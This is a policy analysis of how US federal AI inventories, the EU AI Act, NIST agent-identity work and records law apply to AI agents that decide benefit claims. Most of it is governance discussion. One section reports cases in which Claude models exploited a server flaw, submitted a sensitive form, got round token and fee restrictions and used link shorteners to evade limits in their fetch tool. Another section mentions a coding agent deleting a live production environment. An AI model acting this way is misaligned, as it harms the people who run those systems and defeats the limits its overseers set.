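OMB's main protection is that agencies must list every high-impact use individually. For example, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it controls access to the computer systems people use to get benefits, so a security agent that blocks claimants' accounts would need its own entry. An agent that disconnects infected staff laptops might not.

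The status of an agent that rewrites the software for calculating benefits is less clear. The new code will determine what people receive, so the agent's output is arguably a principal basis for benefit decisions. The agency could argue that the basis is the law the code implements, or the judgement of the programmer who tested and approved the code. OMB does not explain how to apply the test to AI-generated code.

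The claims agent could also disappear into the categories if an official looked at its tasks one at a time:

| What the agent does | Category it resembles |
|---|---|
| Reads the claim | Summarising the key points of a lengthy report |
| Searches records | Searching for agency information |
| Requests missing papers | Generating first drafts of communication materials |
| Drafts the decision | Generating first drafts of documents |

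These categories are a poor fit for an agent that sends letters itself and investigates a whole claim. OMB also created them for widely used commercial AI, not for tools built to decide claims. But the argument would be more plausible if the agency bought a commercial agent and had it produce only drafts.

The result then depends on whether the agency considers the use high-impact. OMB's reporting guidance requires an individual entry for any use that an agency has "determined to be high-impact". If the agency decides that its official's signature keeps the use out of that category, the safeguards would not apply, and the agency could claim that the drafts need no such detailed public entry either.

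The agency would still have to publish a summary of its decision if it had first presumed the use to be high-impact. In M-25-21, OMB promised detailed instructions for these summaries, but its 2025 reporting guidance gives a procedure and deadline only for waiver summaries. This route out of the inventory is also inferred from the rules.

### Does an official's signature make a difference?

OMB presumes that AI used to decide claims for critical benefits is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. The best argument against this classification for the agency using the agent is that the official decides the claim and the agent only prepares the paperwork. The official can check the evidence, change the draft and reject its conclusion. Kupor accepts a similar argument for federal hiring when an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning, but he does not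 think human oversight is enough by itself.

Veterans Affairs press secretary Pete Kasperowicz made a related argument when he told Nextgov/FCW that the memo tool "does not make any decisions about the claims". Even if that is true, OMB's test concerns the basis for a decision, not who makes it, and a partly completed memo could be a principal basis for a decision that a person makes. The department labels most of its listed uses high-impact, so there is little reason to assume that it uses this argument to avoid the label.

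Employees' complaints suggest that human processors at Veterans Affairs do not catch every mistake that claims technology makes. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reported that Representative Nikki Budzinski had relayed employees' accounts of the technology producing incorrect information. Employees later said that an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026). These complaints do not prove that the tool's output is a principal basis for decisions, because supervisors also miss mistakes made by human assistants. They are also not evidence about AI agents in particular.

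Suppose the official at the benefits agency receives 80 drafts in an eight-hour day. That leaves six minutes for each claim, and some files are hundreds of pages long. The official will probably approve most drafts after reading little more than the agent's summary. On any sensible reading of the rules, the draft is then a principal basis for the decision, despite the official's signature.

An outsider would find it hard to prove how carefully officials review an agent's drafts, because a signed decision looks the same whether the official spent six minutes or an hour on it. How often officials agree with the agent would not settle the question either. They might approve 98% of drafts because the drafts are good or because nobody has time to check them. An auditor could learn more by slipping drafts with known errors into a test and counting how many the officials correct.

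The agent's work is also harder to review than a simple score because the agent gathers the evidence itself. It might search two employment databases but miss a third, which contains records of the years of work the claimant needs to qualify. The draft denial would then match everything in the file, and an official could read every page carefully and still sign the wrong decision. To review the claim independently, the official would have to check where the agent searched, and perhaps repeat some of the searches.

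The official's signature doesn't cover the agent's letters either. If the agent asks for the wrong document, or doesn't ask for a missing one, the claimant may lose months or have the claim rejected for lack of evidence. The agent can therefore affect the claim before the official sees a draft. An official could approve each letter, but the agency would then save less time than it hoped.

Agencies may not have enough people for this kind of review. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop untenable because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

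Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges, a minimal role and continuous monitoring. He said he would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had isolated a protected zone within them. These are sensible precautions against an agent that damages a network, but they would not reveal that an agent had misread somebody's medical history. Rojas is responsible for IT and security, and the article does not report him applying his view to benefit claims. At the same conference, however, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping people in the loop.

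Still, his remarks are a problem for anyone who relies on the signature. If the benefits agency openly stopped reviewing drafts, the agent's output would become the decision, and the agency could no longer deny that the use was high-impact. It would then owe claimants the safeguards, including suitable human oversight. If the agency instead kept the signature but cut the time for each claim, it could still argue that a person decides. An agency that admits it does not review drafts may therefore face stricter duties than one that only appears to review them.

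### When a supplier adds agent functions

An agency may end up using an agent without intending to. Suppose it lists a commercial tool that summarises claims and correctly decides that the summaries are not high-impact. The following spring, the supplier adds features that let the tool search records, write to claimants and draft decisions.

OMB's definition of a "significant modification" fits this change well. It covers an update to an AI application, or to the context in which an agency uses it, that alters the application's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Changes in functionality or significant changes in scope or purpose can qualify. Agencies must state in their impact assessments how they will reassess the AI after such a modification, and they must design their monitoring to detect changes to the system after deployment.

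These duties apply only to uses that are already high-impact, so they do not cover the summariser. The agency has no impact assessment to revise and no duty under M-25-21 to monitor the tool for changes. It could leave its entry unchanged until the next annual inventory. If the supplier releases the update in January, just after the agency has sent its list to OMB, most of a year could pass before anyone has to look at the entry again.

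The stronger legal argument is that the tool's status changes as soon as its use does. M-25-21 covers both existing and new AI, and its definition of high-impact AI doesn't limit the test to the day an agency first lists a tool. Once officials begin to rely on the drafts, the agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using those functions. So the rules cover the upgraded tool, but they don't ensure that the chief AI officer hears about the upgrade.

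Someone at the agency will probably have to give the tool access to the records, and could notice the change then. But that person may be a system administrator who thinks about passwords and network security, not about whether the tool now affects people's benefits. The agency could then approve the new access without anyone reconsidering the risk label. This is an inference about how an agency might work, and a well-run agency could easily review the label whenever it grants new access.

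### Pilots

The benefits agency might first try the agent on 500 claims at one office. It would have to list the trial, but it could use the exemption from the minimum practices for small, temporary pilots, even though a wrong denial would harm a claimant just as much during a pilot. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months for these pilots. Because the agency handles millions of claims a year, it could describe even a large trial as limited, then extend it when the results are inconclusive.

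Even under the exemption, the agency must, when possible, give people enough notice to make an informed choice about taking part. It could do this for many benefit claims by asking claimants before it sends their files to the agent.

Outsiders would find it difficult to check any of this from the inventory. OMB's nine safeguard questions apply only to fully deployed high-impact uses, so an agency piloting an agent need not report whether it tested the agent or offers an appeal. In one documented case, a Small Business Administration fraud pilot had no entry at all.

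### Agents at the Defense Department

The largest documented group of agents in the federal government is outside the inventory. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI. Earlier in 2026, a senior official said that personnel had created 100,000 agents with it. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the platform's agent-building tool, says that staff have built more than half a million, including over 40,000 in the first week.

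Even the lower figure is about 28 times the number of individual entries in the whole 2025 federal inventory. The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because the inventory counts uses, while these figures count agents that employees made. Many of the agents may be saved instructions for a chatbot, and many employees may have built nearly identical ones or tried theirs only once. Still, with this many agents, an inventory with one entry for each would be unworkable.

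If the Defense Department ran the hypothetical claims agent on an ordinary network to decide its own employees' benefits, claimants would have the same protection as at a civilian agency, but the agent would not appear in any public inventory.

Military agents can fall outside both sets of rules. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes an Army task force that has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports persistent concerns about the power and governance of software agents. M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. This very probably exempts the targeting tool, and may exempt the cyber agents, depending on which networks they defend.

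The same exemption could soon cover more ordinary office work. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department would extend advanced commercial models from its unclassified network to its secret and top-secret ones, according to Harper. On the unclassified network, an agent that ranks employees for promotion would be presumed high-impact if its ranking was a principal basis for deciding whom to promote. If the department moved the agent to a classified network, M-25-21 would probably no longer apply, though the agent's effect on employees would be the same.

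The Defense Department's AI is outside the inventory, but GAO has still examined it. GAO left the department out of its 2023 inventory audit because it had recently issued other reports on the department's AI. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the work they do. Such a map could serve some of an inventory's purposes inside the department, but the public would see it only if officials chose to publish it.

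### Outside agents on government websites

An agency's inventory lists the AI that the agency uses, or that others use on its behalf, but not the agents that companies or members of the public send to its websites. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States.

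Across the cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

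These agents would not have appeared in a federal inventory under any definition of AI, because the agencies were not using them. M-25-21 did not cover them either, since it applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire. Anthropic notified the affected agencies and briefed the White House. An agency has to rely on its own website's security and on companies' willingness to report what their agents did.

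A claimant and a benefits agency could also both use AI agents. The claimant might use a commercial agent to fill in the form, find the supporting papers and answer the agency's letters. The agency would have to consider only its own agent for the inventory, although a mistake by either agent could cause the claimant to lose the benefit.

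## How does the EU AI Act classify an AI agent?

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. It classifies the benefits agent mainly by what the agent is for, which its supplier largely determines when describing the product. Under US federal rules, the agent's status depends instead on how much officials rely on its drafts.

### Models, systems and high-risk systems

Some of the act's duties fall on the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models that most agents run on. Others apply to AI systems, and the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent's system includes the model, its interface and the software that lets the agent search records or send letters. Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a non-profit, calls this software "scaffolding" in the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*.

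According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent's classification depends on its application domain, not its architecture. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs outside safety checks, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and public benefits. Annex III is exhaustive, so an agent whose purpose isn't listed there is not high-risk by this route, however independently it works.

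The act classifies an AI agent by its "intended purpose", defined as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, also includes the definitions of the two main parties, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A public agency can be a provider or a deployer.

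Some rules apply even to agents that are not high-risk. For example, the Act bans using agents for certain kinds of harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 its transparency rules have applied to agents meant to interact with people.

### What the Commission has said about agents

In 2025, the European Commission dealt with agents mainly through the models they run on. It endorsed a code of practice under which the makers of the most capable models consider a model's autonomy and its use in agents when managing its risks.

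In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its advice website, the European Commission considers the act's definitions of a system and a model "sufficient to cover AI agents". It acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term inconsistently, but says that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and take actions that may affect that environment. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". An earlier version of the answer gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but that date has since changed.

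The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), added the words "Agentic AI" to the act in July 2026. The words appear in a list of codes that describe which technologies an outside certification body is competent to assess. They do not create a risk category, and among the systems in Annex III, the codes currently matter only for biometric ones.

Officials in the EU therefore have to decide what a tool is for, but not whether it is an agent, before they classify it. The European Commission addressed that question of purpose in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, which the Commission planned to adopt by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the software company Secure Privacy.

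### An agent sold for benefit claims

Suppose a company sells a European benefits agency the same kind of agent for unemployment claims, again with an official signing each decision. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, so the agent is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The Commission gives a very similar example of a system that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler.

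The official's signature does not take the agent off the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having it does not exempt them. It takes the same view of software that flags applications for possible fraud, even if a case handler then takes over, because the flag determines who faces delay and further scrutiny. American officials can argue that such a flag is not a principal basis for a decision, but this would be much harder to argue in the EU.

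The company is the provider, so it must manage the agent's risks, document how the agent works and show that it meets the act's requirements. The agency, as deployer, must use the agent as instructed, assess its effects on fundamental rights and assign people to oversee it. If the agency builds the agent itself, or has a contractor build it and runs it under its own name, it also takes on the provider's duties.

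### A general agent given the same claims

Suppose the agency has instead bought a general-purpose agent for office work, and an official tells it to work through the same claims. It may do exactly what the specialised agent did, but its classification depends on how its supplier described it.

Some suppliers present their agents as suitable for almost any task. If a supplier doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses across its contracts, instructions and advertising, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The agent would be high-risk from the day the supplier sold it. For example, excluding benefit decisions in the terms of service would not keep an agent out of the high-risk category if the supplier's sales material shows it making them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that excluding high-risk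 uses consistently may be difficult, because many companies explicitly promote general-purpose AI for work such as recruitment and public-sector decisions.

A more careful supplier might exclude benefit decisions in all its materials, so the agent would not be high-risk when the agency bought it. But under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the agency used the agent for benefit decisions, it could become responsible for documenting and testing software that it didn't build and can't inspect.

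The original supplier must normally help the new provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, this help includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A supplier that fails to provide it can face a fine. However, the supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A supplier that excludes benefit decisions will probably specify this too, so the agency may have a provider's duties without any right under Article 25 to the information it needs to meet them.

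| How the agency gets its agent | Is it high-risk? | Who is the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys an agent sold for deciding claims | Yes | The supplier |
| Builds an agent for deciding claims | Yes | The agency |
| Uses a general agent whose supplier did not consistently exclude such work | Yes, under the draft guidelines | The supplier |
| Uses a general agent whose supplier did exclude it | Yes, if the agency has changed the agent's purpose | The agency |

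The last row is the least certain, because an official who types an instruction may not have changed the agent's intended purpose. The act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a predictable use outside the intended purpose. If the official has only misused the agent, it may not have become high-risk. If the official has changed its purpose, one employee can make the agency a provider without telling anyone. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

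A change of provider can also change the supervisor. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive power to supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If an AI company sells an agency an agent built on its own model, the AI Office would usually supervise the company, and a national authority would supervise the agency. If the agency became the provider, the national authority would presumably supervise it as both provider and user.

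### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk label if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. Under Article 6(3), it must be intended to do at least one of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
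4. prepare for an assessment.

The Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly. Its examples from benefits offices show where it would draw the line:

| What the AI does | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that a case handler also reviews | Exempt |
| Answers factual questions about an applicant, such as their age | Exempt |
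| Answers legal questions specific to an applicant's case | High-risk |
| Flags applications for possible fraud | High-risk |
| Prioritises applications for social housing | High-risk |
| Suggests which official should assess an application | Outside Annex III, so no exemption needed |

The summariser of medical reports is exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. But the provider decides whether its system qualifies before selling it or putting it into service, and may never learn whether busy case handlers read anything except the summary. The Commission's rule on signatures seemed to avoid this problem.

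A system on the list does not qualify for the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting which applicants will commit fraud is profiling, but sorting them by age may not be. A tool that only translates applications could therefore lose its exemption if its supplier added a score for each applicant's honesty.

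The claims agent would not qualify for the exemption, because it proposes an outcome for each case. Its supplier might try to divide it into separate tools, some of which look only preparatory. The Commission anticipates this in its guidance and would assess the tools together if their combined output materially influences individual decisions. It expressly applies this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A lawyer named Horion told Pinsent Masons, a law firm that publishes legal news, that the guidance effectively closes off artificial splitting as a route to the exemption.

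The Commission's draft is less consistent about harmless parts of an agentic system. One passage allows an exemption for preparatory functions that are separable and don't feed into the assessment of a case. Another appears to deny the exemption to any system that is part of an agentic system. If the final version kept both passages, a supplier of translation software could not be sure whether connecting the software to an agent would make it high-risk.

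### The EU database

The act also provides for an EU database of AI systems. Unlike the US inventory, it covers only systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, and its entries come from suppliers as well as agencies.

Providers must register their high-risk systems before selling them or putting them into service. They must also register any system they have exempted under Article 6(3), according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024). Public authorities must register their own use of high-risk systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*. Their entries include a summary of the assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. If they find that the provider hasn't registered a high-risk system, they may not use it.

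The public should therefore be able to see both the claims agent and the agency using it. They would see an exempt summariser but not which agency uses it, because a public authority does not have to register its use of an exempt system. A general agent whose supplier excludes benefit decisions would not appear at all until someone at the agency realised that using it for claims had made it high-risk. The US tax agency missed ID.me's AI in much the same way.

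Even a complete database would not show how many agents public authorities use, because the registration forms have no field to identify agents. High-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Authorities register systems for critical infrastructure at the national level.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending the registration of exempt systems. Legislators kept the requirement in the Digital Omnibus, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why their system qualifies for the exemption or list the countries where it is available. They still have to name the condition they rely on, so outsiders will see that a company considers its tool "preparatory" but not why.

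The provider must still document its full reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. They can also order corrections and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules. These outside checks are stronger than those in the US system, although an authority needs some reason to look at a particular system.

### When the duties begin

Public authorities don't yet have to meet any of the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready:

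| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as deciding benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers the rules for classifying systems and most of the resulting duties, but not the registration article, which is in a different section of the act. On a literal reading, that article has applied since August 2026, but it probably has no effect yet because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

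If a system is already in use when the rules begin, the high-risk duties normally apply to it only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that starts using a claims agent in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without the high-risk safeguards, though data protection law would still apply. A significant design change would end this grace period early, which could easily happen if the supplier updates the product often.

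### Does the act already cover agents?

*Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report from The Future Society by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, argues that the act already covers agents. In his talk on the report, Staes-Polet says that the act imposes requirements on both the models and the agent systems built on them. He and Oueslati also match possible safeguards to the act's articles, and they give model makers particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources.

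Less than a year later, Oueslati co-wrote a much more critical article with Gardhouse, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, which argues that legislators did not write the act with agents in mind and left critical gaps. The two positions are compatible, since a law can apply to agents without dealing well with the risks they create.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accepts that most agents are AI systems but says it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk label by describing an intended purpose outside Annex III, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use the agent. It says the Commission's draft provides much-needed clarity. The draft addresses providers that advertise an agent for everything and then disclaim the consequences. It does less about cases where the provider is careful but its customers are not, and it may encourage more providers to exclude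 high-risk uses, which would shift responsibility to agencies.

Later changes are also a problem, because an agent can gain new abilities without anyone rewriting its documentation. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that a system on the Annex III list is high-risk because of the purpose its provider specified. If the agency lets its claims agent release payments as well as draft decisions, this could be a "substantial modification", which would make the agency the provider. But the act uses that term for changes the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. A supplier that had planned for customers to connect payment systems could argue that the agency's change was not a substantial modification.

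Agents that are not high-risk have no such original assessment to compare a change with. If a supplier's update turns a meeting assistant into one that can decide claims, the way to classify it under the act is to look at its intended purpose again. The supplier should notice that the purpose has changed if it advertises the new ability. Otherwise, the agency would have to notice.

Shared responsibility is hardest to assign when agents interact. Suppose a claimant's agent waits for the benefits agency to confirm that a document has arrived, while the agency's agent waits for the claimant to confirm that the file is complete. The deadline passes and the claim lapses, although neither agent did anything harmful by itself. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points to existing rules that require model makers to evaluate tendencies towards collusion and miscoordination.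 Gardhouse and Oueslati reply that the code of practice gives no guidance on how to reduce risks that arise only between agents, or on whether model makers are responsible for them.

The list of high-risk purposes leaves out some powerful agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention in Tech Policy Press that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment in December 2025. A similar agent at a benefits agency could delete the records that claims depend on. If its only purpose was to maintain software, it would probably not be high-risk under Annex III, and neither its supplier nor the agency would have to register it.

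## What could bring unlisted agents under oversight?

Officials who manage networks, contracts and archives may come across an agent that no inventory lists. A coding agent, for example, can fall outside both the US safeguards and the EU's high-risk list, but it can't delete a benefits agency's records unless somebody gives it access to them. Somebody also has to buy or build the agent, and its work may leave traces in logs and case files. Most of these officials are not looking for unfair decisions, though, and could approve an agent that wrongly denies benefits.

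### Security authorisation

Before a federal agency runs an information system, a senior official must authorise it by accepting its security risks in writing. The official relies on tests of the system's security controls, such as limits on who can log in. The agency selects these controls from NIST's catalogue. An agent has to run on an authorised system whether or not anyone calls the agent AI, so security staff may find agents that are missing from the inventory.

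But an authorisation covers a whole system, which can contain many tools. If the benefits agency adds an agent to an office suite that it authorised years ago, security staff may treat it as a minor new feature. They may also know little about how other offices use products that come with a security certificate, because the certificate doesn't record uses such as drafting decisions on claims. The Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that he would like the IRS to use more commercial AI that the General Services Administration has certified as secure, because it costs less than custom development.

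Security reviews also have a limited purpose. NIST is writing "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue to particular kinds of AI, and two of the five planned overlays cover agents that work alone or together. The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Suppose the claims agent searches only permitted databases and leaks nothing, but overlooks the one that contains a claimant's work history. It could pass a security review and still draft a wrongful denial.

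NIST published its plan for the overlays in August 2025. By October 2026 the project page had an outline for predictive AI but none for agents. The overlays will also be optional, since NIST lets organisations adopt only the suggestions they find relevant.

Privacy rules come closer to protecting claimants because they limit how an agency uses personal information. However, GAO found that as of January 2026, OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges experts had identified in using AI.

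### Accounts and identifiers for agents

An agent has to log in to search a database. If it has its own account, the log shows which software ran each search, and a security officer who notices an unfamiliar account can ask what it is for. But many agents have no account of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its security specialists, explains that people commonly give agents their passwords, or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The log then records the agent's work as the employee's. At the benefits agency, it might show that one caseworker looked up 3,000 employment histories in one day. An auditor could guess from the number that software had done it, but could not tell whether the caseworker had read any of the results.

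Account managers can also limit an agent's permissions. The NIST post warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and could delete entire datasets. Tight permissions are more likely than an inventory entry to stop a coding agent from deleting claims. They are much less useful against an agent that misuses data it is allowed to see.

NIST's specialists want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project on this. Technology companies are already building registries of agents. The main benefit for oversight would be knowing which agents exist and who is responsible for them.

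Such a register would avoid much of the dispute over what counts as an agent. NIST (2026) loosely defines AI agents as software systems that use data and algorithms to perform tasks autonomously, but its project covers software agents in general. A script that copies claims and an agent that investigates them would both need identifiers, so nobody would have to decide which was AI before registering it.

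An automated register could also handle numbers too large for an annual inventory, such as the 100,000 or more agents that Defense Department staff have created. It could include agents that exist for only a few minutes, which an annual inventory would probably never record.

The register alone, though, would not show what an agent is for. It might show that an agent can read the earnings database and send email, but not that it chooses which claimants have to supply more documents. An agency could fix this by refusing to issue an identifier until someone names the inventory entry that covers the agent's work. That would go beyond NIST's proposal, which is about security.

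IT staff would do much of the work, because they would have to replace shared passwords and old access keys. They would also have to deal with agents that employees run on their own computers. NIST says a central register is hard to maintain for such agents. The government could not safely publish the whole register, because attackers could use it to find the accounts with access to the most valuable data. The register also would not cover the agents that claimants send to government websites. Organisations may struggle to tell such an agent from a person, especially if the claimant has shared a password with it.

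NIST's work on identifiers is still at an early stage. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) still asks for comments on the project's scope, feasibility and value.

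The project is related to NIST's wider standards initiative for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes industry-led standards, protocols and research, none of which would show the public which agents an agency uses or give a claimant a way to appeal. The law firm Pillsbury says that NIST's initiatives are not binding but that its frameworks often influence procurement standards. Agencies might therefore require identifiers in contracts before OMB asks for them in inventories.

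### Suppliers and their contracts

OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI when appropriate. This addresses the problem that led the IRS to omit ID.me from its inventory: the IRS did not know that the supplier used AI. Disclosure also takes little effort from the agency, because the supplier usually knows what is in its own product.

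A supplier can disclose that a product contains AI without explaining what the AI can do. It could truthfully disclose that its case-management software uses AI to summarise files, then a year later add a function that writes to claimants. A contract can require the supplier to give notice before each such change. Even then, the supplier may not know whether officials read the files themselves or rely on the summaries.

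There is little evidence yet of how well disclosure works. IRS procurement officials expected it to help, but GAO made no recommendation about new contracts, partly because OMB's requirements had only recently taken effect.

GAO recommended that the IRS search its existing contracts for undeclared AI. Procurement officials had already tried keywords from OMB's guidance, but had not asked the AI governance team to suggest others or help choose which results to examine. Contracts often describe a service by its outcome, so "identity proofing" might have been a better search term for finding ID.me than "machine learning". Searching for verbs such as "send", "approve" and "update" might help find agents, but would also turn up a lot of ordinary software.

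Running a search of contracts takes little effort, but staff have to read the results. The IRS procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff between May and June 2025, and those who remained also had contracts to renew. The agency's AI tool for searching contracts could reduce the work. But a contract search would not find an agent that an employee built with a general-purpose assistant, because the contract covers only the assistant.

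### Records of what an agent did

To check the claims agent's work, an official would need to know which databases it searched, what it found and which letters it sent. Federal records law determines how much of this an agency must keep. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees agencies' records, explained how the law applies to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Whether something is a federal record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, used it for official business or shared it. Using AI does not by itself create a record.

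This test is easier to meet than OMB's principal-basis test. If an official says the agent's draft only informed a decision, the agency has still used the draft for official business, so it may be a record even if the agency decides the agent is not high-impact.

The National Archives memo lists five common uses of AI, including research, summarising and drafting, but no agents. Its rules would probably apply to the claims agent as follows:

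| Material | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A letter the agent sends to a claimant | A record, which the agency keeps for as long as similar letters |
| A draft decision that an official edits and signs | A record if the agency saves and uses it, but the agency may be able to destroy it once the final decision exists |
| A log of searches that stays inside the AI platform | Not a record merely because the platform retains it |
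| The same log, after the agency captures it for an investigation | A record |
| Commercial agent software | Not a record unless the agency or its contractor significantly modifies it |
| Documents about buying and operating the agent | Records |

The search log could matter most to a claimant, because it may be the only evidence that the agent never looked in the right database. But the agency may not have to preserve the log before it begins an investigation, so a claimant who discovers the mistake six months later may find that the log no longer exists.

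An agency can avoid this by deciding in advance that such logs belong in the claim file. The memo gives a similar example of an agency that requires staff who answer Freedom of Information Act requests to keep the prompts they used to search for records, in case they have to document the search later. The memo also requires agencies' records policies to protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by the government, which is a good reason to keep the claims agent's log.

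Keeping every log would be expensive and would create another store of personal information to protect. In *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, Will (2026) cites an official who said government-wide purchasing deals for AI already had more than 3.4 million users in May. An agency could limit the cost by keeping full logs only for agents that handle individual cases.

Officials could also misunderstand how much the memo exempts. The memo says that commercial programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini are probably not records themselves. What an employee produces with them can still be a record. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) instead reported that uses of these programs are probably not records.

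Records law does not determine whether an agency should use an agent. The covering memo in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026) says the guidance sets no policy on AI governance, privacy, security or ethical use.

### Inspectors general and other auditors

Inspectors general can examine contracts, accounts and logs together, and can ask whether an agent is denying valid claims. They don't need an inventory entry to begin, as the Small Business Administration's unlisted fraud pilot showed.

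Audits can also lead to new inventory entries, such as the IRS's entries for ID.me. But GAO's main audit of the agency's AI took almost two years, and a supplier could change an agent's functions many times in that time. Auditors can examine only a few programmes at once, and they can't force an agency to adopt their recommendations. They also depend on the evidence the agency has kept. If the benefits agency had deleted the agent's search logs, an inspector general might establish that a denial was wrong but not why the agent had proposed it.

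The Dutch audit of the whole algorithm register is a broader approach, but the government's latest annual report gives no results from it.

### What inventories could ask about agents

A new legal definition of AI would do little to bring the claims agent under oversight, because the agent already counts as AI. It also fits the statutory definition that President Trump's September order uses for "super intelligence". That definition, which Giella quotes, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

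Better questions on the inventory form would help more. OMB could restore its 2024 question about whether a tool can act without human intervention, this time for all uses. It could also ask which systems the AI can read, which it can change, and whether it can send messages to people outside the agency. With those answers, a reader would be unlikely to mistake the claims agent for a drafting assistant.

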